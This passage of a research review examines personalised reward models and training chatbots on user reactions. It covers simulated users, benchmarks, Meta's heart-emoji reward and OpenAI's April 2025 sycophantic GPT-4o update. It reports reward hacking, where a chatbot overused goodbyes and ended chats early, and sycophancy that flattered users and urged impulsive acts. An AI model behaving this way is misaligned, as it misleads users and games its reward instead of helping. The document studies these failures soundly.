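On this estimate, more substantive answers accounted for over half of the gain from these traits, but flattery and warmth accounted for a good part. These are correlations, and the reliability check compared GPT-5.4 only with itself. The levels were also low, with the individual model averaging 3.1 out of 10 for sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues worry about a cycle in which people reward a trait, training strengthens it, and people reward it again. Their experiment covers one round of this cycle, in conversations lasting minutes, and cannot show what months of use would do.

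### Two years later, and in behaviour

After the conversations, participants read what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. Although the share using chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32%, 92% agreed that the text still represented their preferences. Nearly half edited it, mostly lightly. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50% of participants.

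This suggests that people's stated wishes lasted, though people may be reluctant to reject what they said before. It is weaker evidence that their ratings would stay the same, and the individual model learned from ratings. Nobody rated the 2023 answers again, and the gain from personalisation was too small to show that each person's taste had lasted.

Participants' behaviour often didn't match their judgements. Their highest-rated model was also the one they would pay most for in 72% of cases, but the model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, was their stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time. Picking at random among the four models would have matched 25% of the time. A developer who rewarded attention or message length would therefore have learned something quite different from these participants' preferences. The test puts behavioural data at a slight disadvantage, because participants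 were told to talk to every model, which they would have no reason to do in an ordinary product.

### GPT-4o in place of the participants

Researchers often test personalisation on simulated users because testing on real ones is slow and expensive. Kirk and colleagues checked this practice by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographics, stated wishes and description of their values, and having it repeat the experiment as that person. In one version, it read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In another, it held new conversations with the models before ranking them.

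| | Reading the person's conversations | Holding its own conversations | The person's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's overall scores for the models | 0.99 | 0.98 | not applicable |
| Correct favourite | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |
| Agreement with the person's ranking (Kendall's τ) | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

The last column compares each participant's ranking with the ratings they gave in the same round. This benchmark is demanding because people are likely to be more consistent within minutes than from one month to the next.

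The near-perfect correlations are less impressive than they sound because they rest on only four models. The simulation given the participants' conversations ranked the pooled model above the individual one. In a third version, where GPT-4o began with the participant's real opening message, the generic and prompted models swapped places. All three versions reproduced people's preference for the two trained models over the two untrained ones.

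For individuals, the results are poor even by a modest standard. Consider a guesser who ignores the participant and always gives the order individual, pooled, generic, prompted. People's rankings show how often each model beat each other one, and from the difference between wins and losses for the six pairs, this guesser's average τ would be

(0.02 + 0.18 + 0.30 + 0.16 + 0.28 + 0.14) / 6 = 0.18

GPT-4o did slightly better than that when it read the participant's conversations, and worse when it held its own. Always naming the individual model as the favourite would be right about a third of the time, which is no worse than GPT-4o's 32.3%. (The guesser needs to know the overall order in advance, but that is the part the simulations mostly got right.)

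Position bias helps explain why the averages can be accurate when the individual judgements are so weak. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model in its list best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2% of the time. People chose the models in the corresponding positions on the screen 24.1% and 28.6% of the time. Because the order was random, GPT-4o's bias cancelled out over many rounds, but it determined a large share of the individual rankings.

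When GPT-4o simulated the users, it also chose different topics. It preferred familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, while people brought up abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict and recent news. It wrote polished text, flattered the models and repeated details from its profile. In response, the models gave more opinionated and more specific answers than they gave to people. When a real user became more sycophantic, the model's next answer tended to be more sycophantic too, but when a simulated user did, the model's sycophancy fell slightly. A developer who tested only on simulations could therefore miss sycophancy escalating between a model and a real user.

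### Personalisation methods tested only on simulations

The user-vector method had done much better with simulated users than it did with real ones. In their test on PRISM, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o play 70 users and choose between answers from a model with user vectors and one trained by ordinary DPO. GPT-4o chose the personalised model 65% of the time, whereas real people in PRISM-X preferred it 51% of the time.

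The two figures are not directly comparable because Li and colleagues counted a tie as a win for both sides, judged single answers instead of whole conversations, and showed GPT-4o some of the user's other ratings. The same variant had won only 51% in their smaller test with 20 users. The simulated users in PRISM-X also found little difference between the individual and pooled models, so role-play alone can't account for the gap. Still, the earlier result would have led readers to expect a benefit from personalisation that the people concerned barely noticed.

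Simulations may be good enough to find large differences between models that most people would agree on. They provide much weaker evidence that a method suits individuals, because that claim depends on the judgements GPT-4o could hardly predict.

Other studies have found similar results. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) reports that language models agreed poorly with real users when judging from personas, which are short descriptions of those users. Agreement rose above 80% on either-or questions when the model could express doubt and the researchers kept only its most certain answers. People who judged on someone else's behalf did about as well as the models overall, which suggests that the descriptions often contain too little information. Adding detail may not solve this. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), detailed personas produced much the same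 preferences as personas with no features.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four language models as judges of personalised research reports. Even when given examples and information about the user, the models predicted real users' satisfaction no better than always giving the most common answer. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) cites Hu and colleagues' test of 45 models, in which even strong models did not reliably simulate groups of people.

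Giving GPT-4o a written profile is a common way to simulate a person, but not the best available. *HumanLM* (2026) trains a simulator on what people wrote. In a test with 111 participants, 68.6% said its replies to online posts were "most similar" or "nearly identical" to their own. Writing a similar reply is a different task from choosing the same answer, so such a simulator would still need a test like PRISM-X before it could replace people in judging personalisation.

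### Which kinds of profile people accept

At the end of the experiment, participants rated six sources of information that an AI could use to personalise its answers. They scored each source for usefulness, comfort and the control it left them, and the table gives the average of the three scores.

| Source of information | Acceptability out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Wishes the user has written down | 76 |
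| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological traits, such as mood or personality | 50 |
| Physical reactions, such as facial expressions | 36 |

Kirk and colleagues call the first two active, because the user deliberately gives an opinion, and the other four passive. The active methods averaged 74 and the passive ones 53. Chat history scored relatively well on usefulness but worse on control and comfort. The participants had just spent most of an hour giving ratings, so they may have been unusually comfortable with that method.

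Participants found written wishes the most acceptable data for personalisation, but models prompted with those wishes did worse than a model given no information about the participants. User vectors are learned from ratings, which participants found almost as acceptable, but most chatbot users will never rate dozens of answers.

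## Giving a reward model a user's profile

Many chatbot users leave a long record of what they have asked. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tested whether reward models can use such a record to predict which of two answers suits a particular person.

### Answers written to fit or miss one person's criteria

The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, about the arts, personal life and society. They come from LaMP-QA, a dataset of questions that people posted along with an account of their situation. For each question, LaMP-QA lists criteria that a good answer should meet, taken from what the user wrote. Ma and colleagues made each test item in three steps:

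1. Search software picks the ten past posts by the same user that are most relevant to the new question. These posts are the user profile.
2. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reads the question, the profile and the criteria, and writes an answer of at most 100 words that covers the criteria. This is the chosen answer.
3. Gemini writes another answer from the same material, but this time the prompt presents the criteria as things to avoid. This is the rejected answer.

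One user asked, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The criteria included communication with the supervisor and finding a middle ground. The chosen answer recommends talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a change of direction. The rejected answer suggests moving the project towards a newer field but never says whether to tell the supervisor. A reader could see that omission without knowing anything about the student.

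Five annotators divided the answers among themselves and scored each from 1 to 5. Gemini rewrote the answers they found unsatisfactory. The table shows the range of average scores across the three subjects.

| | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit with the user's criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

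The rejected answers scored lower on every measure, with by far the largest gap in personal fit, though Ma and colleagues conclude that the answers differ only in personal fit. The annotators were not the users, and no user saw either answer, so the labels record which answer meets a list of criteria, not which one the user would have preferred.

Without a profile, the best model, Gemini itself, picked the chosen answer 72–76% of the time, compared with 98–99% when it also received the criteria. Ma and colleagues treat the gap as room for improvement through personalisation. Personalisation may not close all of it, because ten old posts may not reveal what the user wants to know this time. Simple classifiers given only stylistic features, such as sentence length or the frequency of function words, reached 61–65%, so the chosen and rejected answers also differ somewhat in style.

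### Raw history and written criteria

Pasting the ten posts into a reward model's prompt lowered its accuracy. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use. A standard reward model is trained on prompts that contain the request the answers should address, so it hasn't been trained to use ten old posts on other subjects. It would have to infer the user's wishes from the posts and then apply them to the new question.

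To fix this, they trained a separate language model, the planner, to turn a question and a profile into a list of likely criteria. The reward model then receives the question, the criteria and an answer, which is much closer to an ordinary prompt with instructions. This recovered the lost accuracy and often gave better results than using no profile.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the user's history. The planner learned from thousands of LaMP-QA questions and their criteria, so it may have learned what people who ask such questions generally want. The comparison doesn't include a planner that saw only the question. Even without the ten old posts, one could guess that the doctoral student wanted advice about the supervisor.

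Training a reward model with profiles gave mixed results when Ma and colleagues tried it with five methods on two sizes of Llama, so the mismatch may not be the whole problem. Adding a summary of the user raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter model but lowered it in 10 of 15 with the 3-billion-parameter one. The best score in every subject (69–71%) came from the smaller model with plain Bradley–Terry training and no summary. The comparison is imperfect because, according to the appendix, even this version received some other information about the user. The training data also came from Chatbot Arena, so the profiles seen in training were unlike the ones in the test.

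General-purpose language models seem to handle raw profiles better. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's o3 could predict PRISM participants' choices. Its accuracy was 62.4% with no information about the person, 63.3% with demographics and 64.2% with the person's written wishes for how an AI should behave. Accuracy rose to 66.2% when the prompt combined those wishes with the person's ratings of different qualities and a description that o3 had inferred. These gains are small, but they fit the mismatch explanation, since o3 had been trained extensively to follow long and varied prompts.

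### Shared components with personal weights

The main alternative does not require the reward model to read about the user at all. It gives each user a reward of the form

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a short list of scores for answer y to prompt x, and w_u is a list of user u's weights for those scores. The scores are the same for every user. The dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results.

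Suppose there are two components, detail and warmth. Answer A scores (2, 0) and answer B scores (1, 1). A user who cares mostly about detail has weights (1.5, 0.5), and one who cares mostly about warmth has weights (0.5, 1.5).

| | Reward for A | Reward for B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers detail | 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 3 | 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 | 73% |
| Prefers warmth | 0.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 0 = 1 | 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 1 = 2 | 27% |
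| Average weights (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 50% |

A single reward for both users would give the answers the same score, while the personal weights correctly predict both users' preferences. In practice the components seldom have such clear meanings, because training produces whatever combinations of features best predict the choices.

Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a shared average and a personal deviation from it. In the example, the deviations are (+0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, +0.5). They fitted this model to PRISM and Community Alignment, using the internal representations of an existing Skywork reward model. They then set all the deviations to zero to see what personalization had contributed.

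On Community Alignment, the fitted model predicted unseen choices about 67% of the time, compared with 64% for the original Skywork model. Removing the per-user deviations changed this by less than 0.1 percentage points, so essentially all of the gain came from the shared weights. For users the model had not seen before, using 5 to 50 of their choices to learn deviations never beat using the shared weights alone.

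The method can find personal tastes when they are strong enough. Eldagla and colleagues altered the PRISM data so that two groups of users had exactly opposite preferences along one direction. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so PRISM has enough data per person to reveal a large, simple difference. Users could still have weaker tastes, or tastes that these representations don't capture well. Even the full models got roughly a third of choices wrong, and the experiment doesn't show how many of those choices were noise.

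The shared reward is also specific to the dataset it was learned from. The one learned from PRISM was right on 59.8% of the Community Alignment pairs, compared with 63.6% for the original Skywork model and 70.5% for the shared reward learned from Community Alignment itself.

A formatting error made an earlier method of this kind, LoRe, seem to work much better than it did. Its published code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could score about 98% by detecting the brackets. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%.

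### Giving users one another's parameters

An easy check on any personalised method is to give each user someone else's parameters. If the results stay the same, the method isn't using what it learned about the individual. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), who had all also worked on Personalized RewardBench, ran this test in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*.

A language model wrote 64 explanations of why a product or place would suit a particular user, based on data from Amazon, Yelp and Google. Each method then chose one of the 64. To adapt to the user before choosing, several methods used up to eight earlier items from each user. Each choice was scored with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that it shares, in the same order, with the user's own text.

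Swapping fitted parameters between users, or swapping examples for the methods that used those instead, changed each trained method's score by at most 0.0008. On the Amazon data, the trained methods' scores ranged from 0.250 to 0.269, so the choice of method affected the score far more than whose parameters or examples it used.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao attribute this to how the candidates were made. The language model already had the user's profile in its prompt when it wrote all 64 explanations. If they all suit the user about equally well, the reward model has no personal differences left to judge. That would be a fault in the benchmark, similar to the problem the Community Alignment researchers found with answers that are too alike. The measure adds to the problem, because the best of the 64 texts shares more words with the user's own text partly by luck, which a reward model can't predict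 from knowledge of the user.

The explanation does not cover the results on PRISM and Community Alignment, where nobody had tailored the answers to the annotator. When Eldagla and colleagues ran a similar swap on those datasets, rewards fitted to other users predicted a user's choices about as well as the user's own reward. But in a synthetic dataset whose users had strong personal tastes, a user's own reward was 40 percentage points more accurate than someone else's.

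Other evidence points to the methods. Zhang and colleagues compared several on filtered versions of PRISM and Chatbot Arena, which keep users and questions where personal taste should matter. An ordinary reward model with no information about the user beat three established personalised methods by 5 to 10 points. (It learned from the unfiltered data, which may have given it an advantage.)

The reward model P-GenRM reads some of a user's past choices, writes a description of the user and a weighted list of criteria, and then scores the answers. Its accuracy was 65.3% on PRISM and 72.7% on Chatbot Arena, compared with 63.3% and 67.2% for the ordinary reward model. When it judged answers using only the preferences of eight similar users, its accuracy fell to 57.7% and 66.9%. This is close to a swap test, and the user's own history clearly mattered. But some of that history may come from earlier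 turns of the same conversation, which would reveal the subject as well as the user's taste.

The swap result on the recommendation data is weak evidence about whether people have stable personal tastes, because a personalised method has hardly any chance to succeed on that benchmark. The failures on PRISM and Community Alignment are stronger evidence against simple personal weights. P-GenRM's advantage suggests that a model that reads a user's choices can pick up information that those weights miss, although its advantage on PRISM is only two points.

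Personalized RewardBench can't settle the matter either, because it has just one question per user, so nobody can learn a user's weights from some answers and test them on others. The rank correlation between its scores and practical performance was 0.26 when the reward models were used to select answers and 0.37 when they were used to train a chatbot, though Ma and colleagues argue that the scores predict how useful a reward model will be in practice. Those figures come from six reward models, and the one that did worst on the benchmark came second in both practical tests. The tests also used the benchmark's own criteria, not users' opinions.

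### When people want their memories used

*Personalized RewardBench* assumes that a good answer draws on what is known about the user. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead had users judge answers to their own questions. Its 87 participants had ChatGPT produce a profile and a list of recent questions from their own accounts, and added events from the past month. For each question, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with nine relevant memories in its prompt and one without any. After quality checks, 821 judgements remained.

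The model's instructions came in three versions: use memories only where they would meaningfully improve the answer (conservative), use them where appropriate (ordinary), or use them whenever possible (aggressive).

| Participants' choice | Conservative | Ordinary | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the answer with memories | 43.3% | 38.7% | 34.6% |
| Preferred the answer without | 40.6% | 41.9% | 49.3% |
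| About the same | 16.1% | 19.4% | 16.2% |

The model that wrote the answers mattered more than the instructions it was given. With the ordinary instructions, people preferred answers with memories to those without by 48% to 37% for Claude and 44% to 35% for GPT, but for Gemini they preferred answers without memories by 60% to 31%. The researchers selected the questions where memories changed the answer most, so these figures don't describe everyday use, where memories often make little difference.

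Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Agreement was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If a person picks their usual favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, we would expect

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

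The repeat rate is consistent with real but fairly noisy preferences. With ten people and 75 pairs, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The disagreements also include changes from a preference to "about the same", not only reversals.

Automatic judges chose answers with memories much more often than people did. On 291 pairs with a strong preference, participants chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time, and a Skywork reward model with the memories in its prompt chose it 81% of the time. The reward model's accuracy on these pairs was 52.9% with the memories and 58.8% without them. A raw profile may mislead a reward model partly by causing it to score an answer higher for matching the personal facts in the prompt, whether or not they help.

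The researchers then fitted a simple model to people's choices, using about a dozen features of each pair. It predicted the choices of participants left out of the fitting with 72.8% accuracy. The number of headings and the length of the answer had the largest weights, followed by how relevant the memories were to the question and whether the answer's assumptions about the user were justified. Without the features of memory use, accuracy was 67.0%. But the model gives everyone the same reward function, based on when people in general want a personal fact used.

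The paper describes 72.8% as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their strong preferences. The maximum possible accuracy may be higher than 73.9%, though. Two choices by the same person can disagree because either one was unusual, while a prediction of the person's usual choice is wrong only if the choice being tested was unusual. Leaving ties aside, if people repeated their choices 74% of the time, a model that always predicted their usual choice could be right up to 85% of the time.

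### Moving a profile to another product

A profile built from activity in one product would be more useful if it also predicted preferences in another. The closest evidence comes from *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, in which Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) used simulated shoppers to try to predict the results of 40 A/B tests. In each test, an online shop had shown customers different versions of a design and compared their behaviour. Half of the tests measured clicks and half subscriptions.

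Claude Sonnet 4.5 role-played about a thousand people, each with a profile written from real data, and rated the versions as each person. The average ratings determined the predicted winner. Benomar and colleagues repeated this with profiles from four sources. The last two rows show the results with only the demographic part of the shop's profiles and with no profile.

| Source of the profiles | Clicks | Subscriptions | Correct out of 40 |
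|---|---|---|---|
| Activity on the shop's own site | 75% | 80% | 31 |
| Public shopping histories | 70% | 90% | 32 |
| Social science surveys | 60% | 75% | 27 |
| Film reviews | 65% | 60% | 25 |
| Demographics only | 65% | 30% | 19 |
| No profile | 45% | 65% | 22 |

The public shopping data did as well as the shop's own data. Profiles from surveys and film reviews did worse, which Benomar and colleagues attribute to their being less related to shopping. There were only 20 tests of each kind, so one test changes a score by 5 points. The ranking of the two shopping sources is therefore not meaningful, and even the gap between shopping histories and film reviews is only seven tests.

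The shopping profiles may also not have moved very far from their original setting. The public data are Amazon purchase histories that volunteers donated, and Benomar and colleagues work at Amazon, although they don't name the shop in the tests. If it is Amazon, both sets of profiles describe Amazon customers.

These results concern averages over simulated people. A simulation can predict which design wins overall while often misjudging individuals, as GPT-4o did in PRISM-X. The results are therefore only weak evidence that a reward model could use a person's shopping profile to predict which chatbot responses that person would prefer. They do suggest that people's past behavior is more useful than their demographics, particularly for predicting subscriptions.

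### Profiles from real activity and invented ones

Developers who lack real profiles often have a language model invent some. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) compared invented profiles with 826 that a language model wrote from people's posts on the social network Bluesky. The invented profiles came from asking a model for plausible users of the product in question, with some randomness.

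The invented users were much more alike than the Bluesky users or PRISM participants. Li and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which is zero when everyone falls into the same category and rises as people spread more evenly over more categories. Entropy for age was 0.64 among the invented users, 2.13 among the Bluesky users and 2.46 among PRISM participants. For country of birth, it was 0.92, 3.61 and 4.33, respectively.

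A large language model then guessed what each person would like, and Li and colleagues trained smaller models on the guesses. They tested the smaller models on records of real users by having them predict from a person's history whether that person would like a new film, book or news article. Models trained with Bluesky profiles did better than those trained with invented profiles in 13 of 15 comparisons. On books, Gemma 3 4B had an F1 score of 0.31 before training, 0.51 after training with invented profiles and 0.64 after training with Bluesky profiles. F1 combines the share of predicted likes that were correct with the share of actual likes that the model found. On news, the two kinds of profile led to nearly equal scores for four of the five models.

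The Bluesky users' profiles helped by giving the large model a more varied set of people to simulate, which is useful for making training data. But those users supplied none of the preferences in the training data and were not the people in the test, so the result doesn't show that a real profile lets a model predict what the profile's owner wants.

The benefit also depended on the task. Training with the Bluesky profiles made predictions about music worse, which Li and colleagues attributed partly to the profiles rarely mentioning music. The training also didn't improve predictions of PRISM participants' choices, perhaps because the profiles had to fit PRISM's fixed demographic categories. Some of the trained models brought up a user's interests when they were irrelevant. When asked about hazardous incidents, one model framed its answer around the user's fondness for *Barbie* and the anime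 series *Tamako Market*.

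## Reaction buttons in Meta AI and ChatGPT

A reaction button records how the person who asked a question judged the answer they got, which a profile can't do. Meta and OpenAI have both used such reactions to train chatbots and have described the side effects.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that Meta needs this evidence because paid annotators do not represent users. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so a reward learned from their labels reflects the researchers' idea of a good answer. The users of a mass product have their own goals, circumstances and values. Anthropic's dataset somewhat supports this argument, since about 20 people produced most of its labels. But the people who press reaction buttons are also a selected group, and a highly selected one in Meta's data.

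### Why Meta chose the heart

Users of Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, can press and hold an answer and choose a heart emoji. Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to learn from, had an obvious meaning and correlated with long-term satisfaction. To check the correlation, they looked at how new users reacted on their first day and whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for how much each person had used the chatbot on the first day.

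| If 10 percentage points more of a user's first-day answers got this reaction | Change in the odds that the user stayed |
|---|---|
| Heart | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

The heart predicted retention best, but only by a small margin. Ten percentage points is also a very large increase for a reaction that only about 0.1% of messages receive. Users who are already enthusiastic may both press hearts and come back, so the regression doesn't show that a chatbot that earned more hearts would keep more users.

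Hearts are concentrated in conversations where people treat the chatbot as a companion, ask for recommendations or want help with personal writing. Users often press the heart to end a conversation warmly. They also give some hearts to factual answers they believe are correct.

### From one heart in a thousand to a reward

Han and colleagues built a training set of a million examples and raised the share with a heart to 10%. Each example recorded up to ten turns of conversation, the latest message, the chatbot's answer and whether the user had pressed the heart. An answer without a heart counted as a negative, even if the user had liked it but not pressed the button. They trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on these examples to predict the probability of a heart.

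Because the training set has so many hearts, that probability is far too high for live traffic. Suppose the team reached 10% by discarding non-hearts at random. The odds of a heart are 1 to 999 in live traffic and 1 to 9 in the training set, so training inflates the odds by a factor of 999/9 = 111. A score of 0.5 means even odds in the training set, which in live traffic corresponds to a probability of

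1 / (1 + 111) = 0.009

or about 0.9%. Even a score of 0.9 means only 7.5%. The correction doesn't change the order of the answers, so it makes no difference when a developer picks the best of several drafts.

The reward model's AUROC was 0.85 on 5,000 later conversations, meaning it scored an answer with a heart above one without in about 85% of random pairings. The two answers in a pairing come from different conversations, so a model could get a high AUROC by detecting that a user is grateful and about to leave, without assessing the answer's quality.

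Han and colleagues tested part of this worry with Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. They kept one random answer from each pair and labelled it as accepted or rejected, as if a user had pressed a button. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. But the prompt gives a strong clue to the label in Meta AI, and it gave none in this test because they picked the answers at random.

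Comparing whole chatbots on the same prompts gives better evidence. Han and colleagues took ten earlier models, none of them trained to earn hearts, and averaged the reward model's predicted scores for each one over 10,000 fixed prompts. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tried the models on live users. Ten models is a small sample, but even the bottom of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80, so the reward model was good at predicting which chatbot would get more hearts.

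That is a narrower skill than predicting which chatbot is better. Han and colleagues found that the reward model distinguished poorly between true and false answers, and that high scores mostly reflected a positive tone. They recommend using the model to block a release only in combination with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

### Three chatbots with different weights

The team then trained three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the heart reward. All three versions also used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' preference pairs. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The model wrote four answers to a prompt, and training moved it towards the best one. Meta tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users.

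| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is well established, although it is an increase from about 1 heart per 1,000 messages to 1.28. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7%. The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users, not prompts, to the three versions, and one user may press many hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

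Han and colleagues describe the helpfulness losses as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little here because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. The score differences are easier to interpret. The formula predicts that annotators will choose an answer scoring 0.25 points higher than another 56% of the time, and one scoring 0.07 points higher 52% of the time. The losses are therefore real but moderate. The scores also come from a model of annotators' preferences, which Han and colleagues themselves argue may not match what users want, so they can't show whether users were worse off.

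The rise in safety violations is harder to dismiss. Users seldom press the heart when a chatbot refuses a request, so the reward model gave low scores even to correct refusals. Using a safety classifier to filter such examples from the training data barely helped. The team left them in and relied on the separate safety reward, which limited the increase to between 1 and 2 percentage points.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The version with the highest weight overused phrases like "bye, sending love!" and ended conversations before the user had finished. In one example, the high-scoring reply to a user's greeting included "It was nice chatting with you." In another, the chatbot kept saying goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as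 the original. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a feature that raises its reward without improving the answer.

The goodbyes, though the most visible fault, can account for little of the 28% gain in hearts. If "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, adding it to another 2.1% of answers raises the total by only about 2%. Most of the gain presumably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues found in the answers. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Answer length changed by no more than 2%, so it contributed little.

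### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The problem involved users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly detailed account of how it happened.

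OpenAI trains its models against several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Its engineers test many small changes separately and then combine the promising ones. This update included fresher data and changes to the handling of user feedback and memory. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

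OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company hasn't published the weights it gave its reward signals, so the table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 0.5 points higher. The last column shows how often a model that began with no preference between the two would give the candid answer after RLHF with β at 0.1.

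| Weight on primary reward | Weight on thumbs reward | Lead of the candid answer | Candid answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | +0.30 | 95% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.06 | 65% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.02 | 45% |

Every row uses the same scores with different weights. Several small shifts in the balance could add up to a very different chatbot.

The results of OpenAI's standard pre-release tests generally looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

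By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weaker safeguard than it looked because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with choices between two answers and how much people use the product. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a reward based on those ratings will produce a more flattering model, which will then score better in the A/B test. The offline and safety tests didn't depend on users' approval, but they didn't measure sycophancy either, so only the expert testers gave any hint of the problem before release.

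*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In the A/B test, people were more likely to come back daily to this version than to the others. Three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

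The two accounts also differ on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later, longer account is more cautious, saying that each change had looked beneficial alone and that several may have contributed once they were combined.

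The caution seems right. OpenAI has published no comparison with a model that had all the other changes but not the thumbs reward. The version it restored was also sycophantic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. The thumbs reward, introduced in April, can't explain the March version's sycophancy, but it may explain why the April version was so much worse.

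Thumbs ratings in Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, show a similar tension. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead to actions at odds with those values. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by validating what the user already thought. Severe potential for distorting beliefs was rare, appearing in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. The higher thumbs-up rate doesn't show that people pressed the button because Claude agreed with them, but a developer who rewarded those clicks would still reward these conversations at a higher rate than ordinary ones.

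### Were agreeable answers already winning?

Ordinary preference labels might be skewed in the same direction, in which case reaction buttons would only add to an existing problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examines whether they are in Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and Community Alignment.

Simply counting how often the preferred answer agrees with the user would be misleading, since users are often right. The researchers therefore had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, grade each example in two steps:

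1. It labels every claim the user makes. A claim can be valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported or contested. It can also be a matter of faith or values, or a personal experience that nobody else can check.
2. It places each answer on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). If an answer fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting, this counts as inappropriate agreement.

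On 299 test examples, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. Applied to the datasets, it gave these results:

| The preferred answer was | Helpful and Harmless | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference (more minus less) | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |

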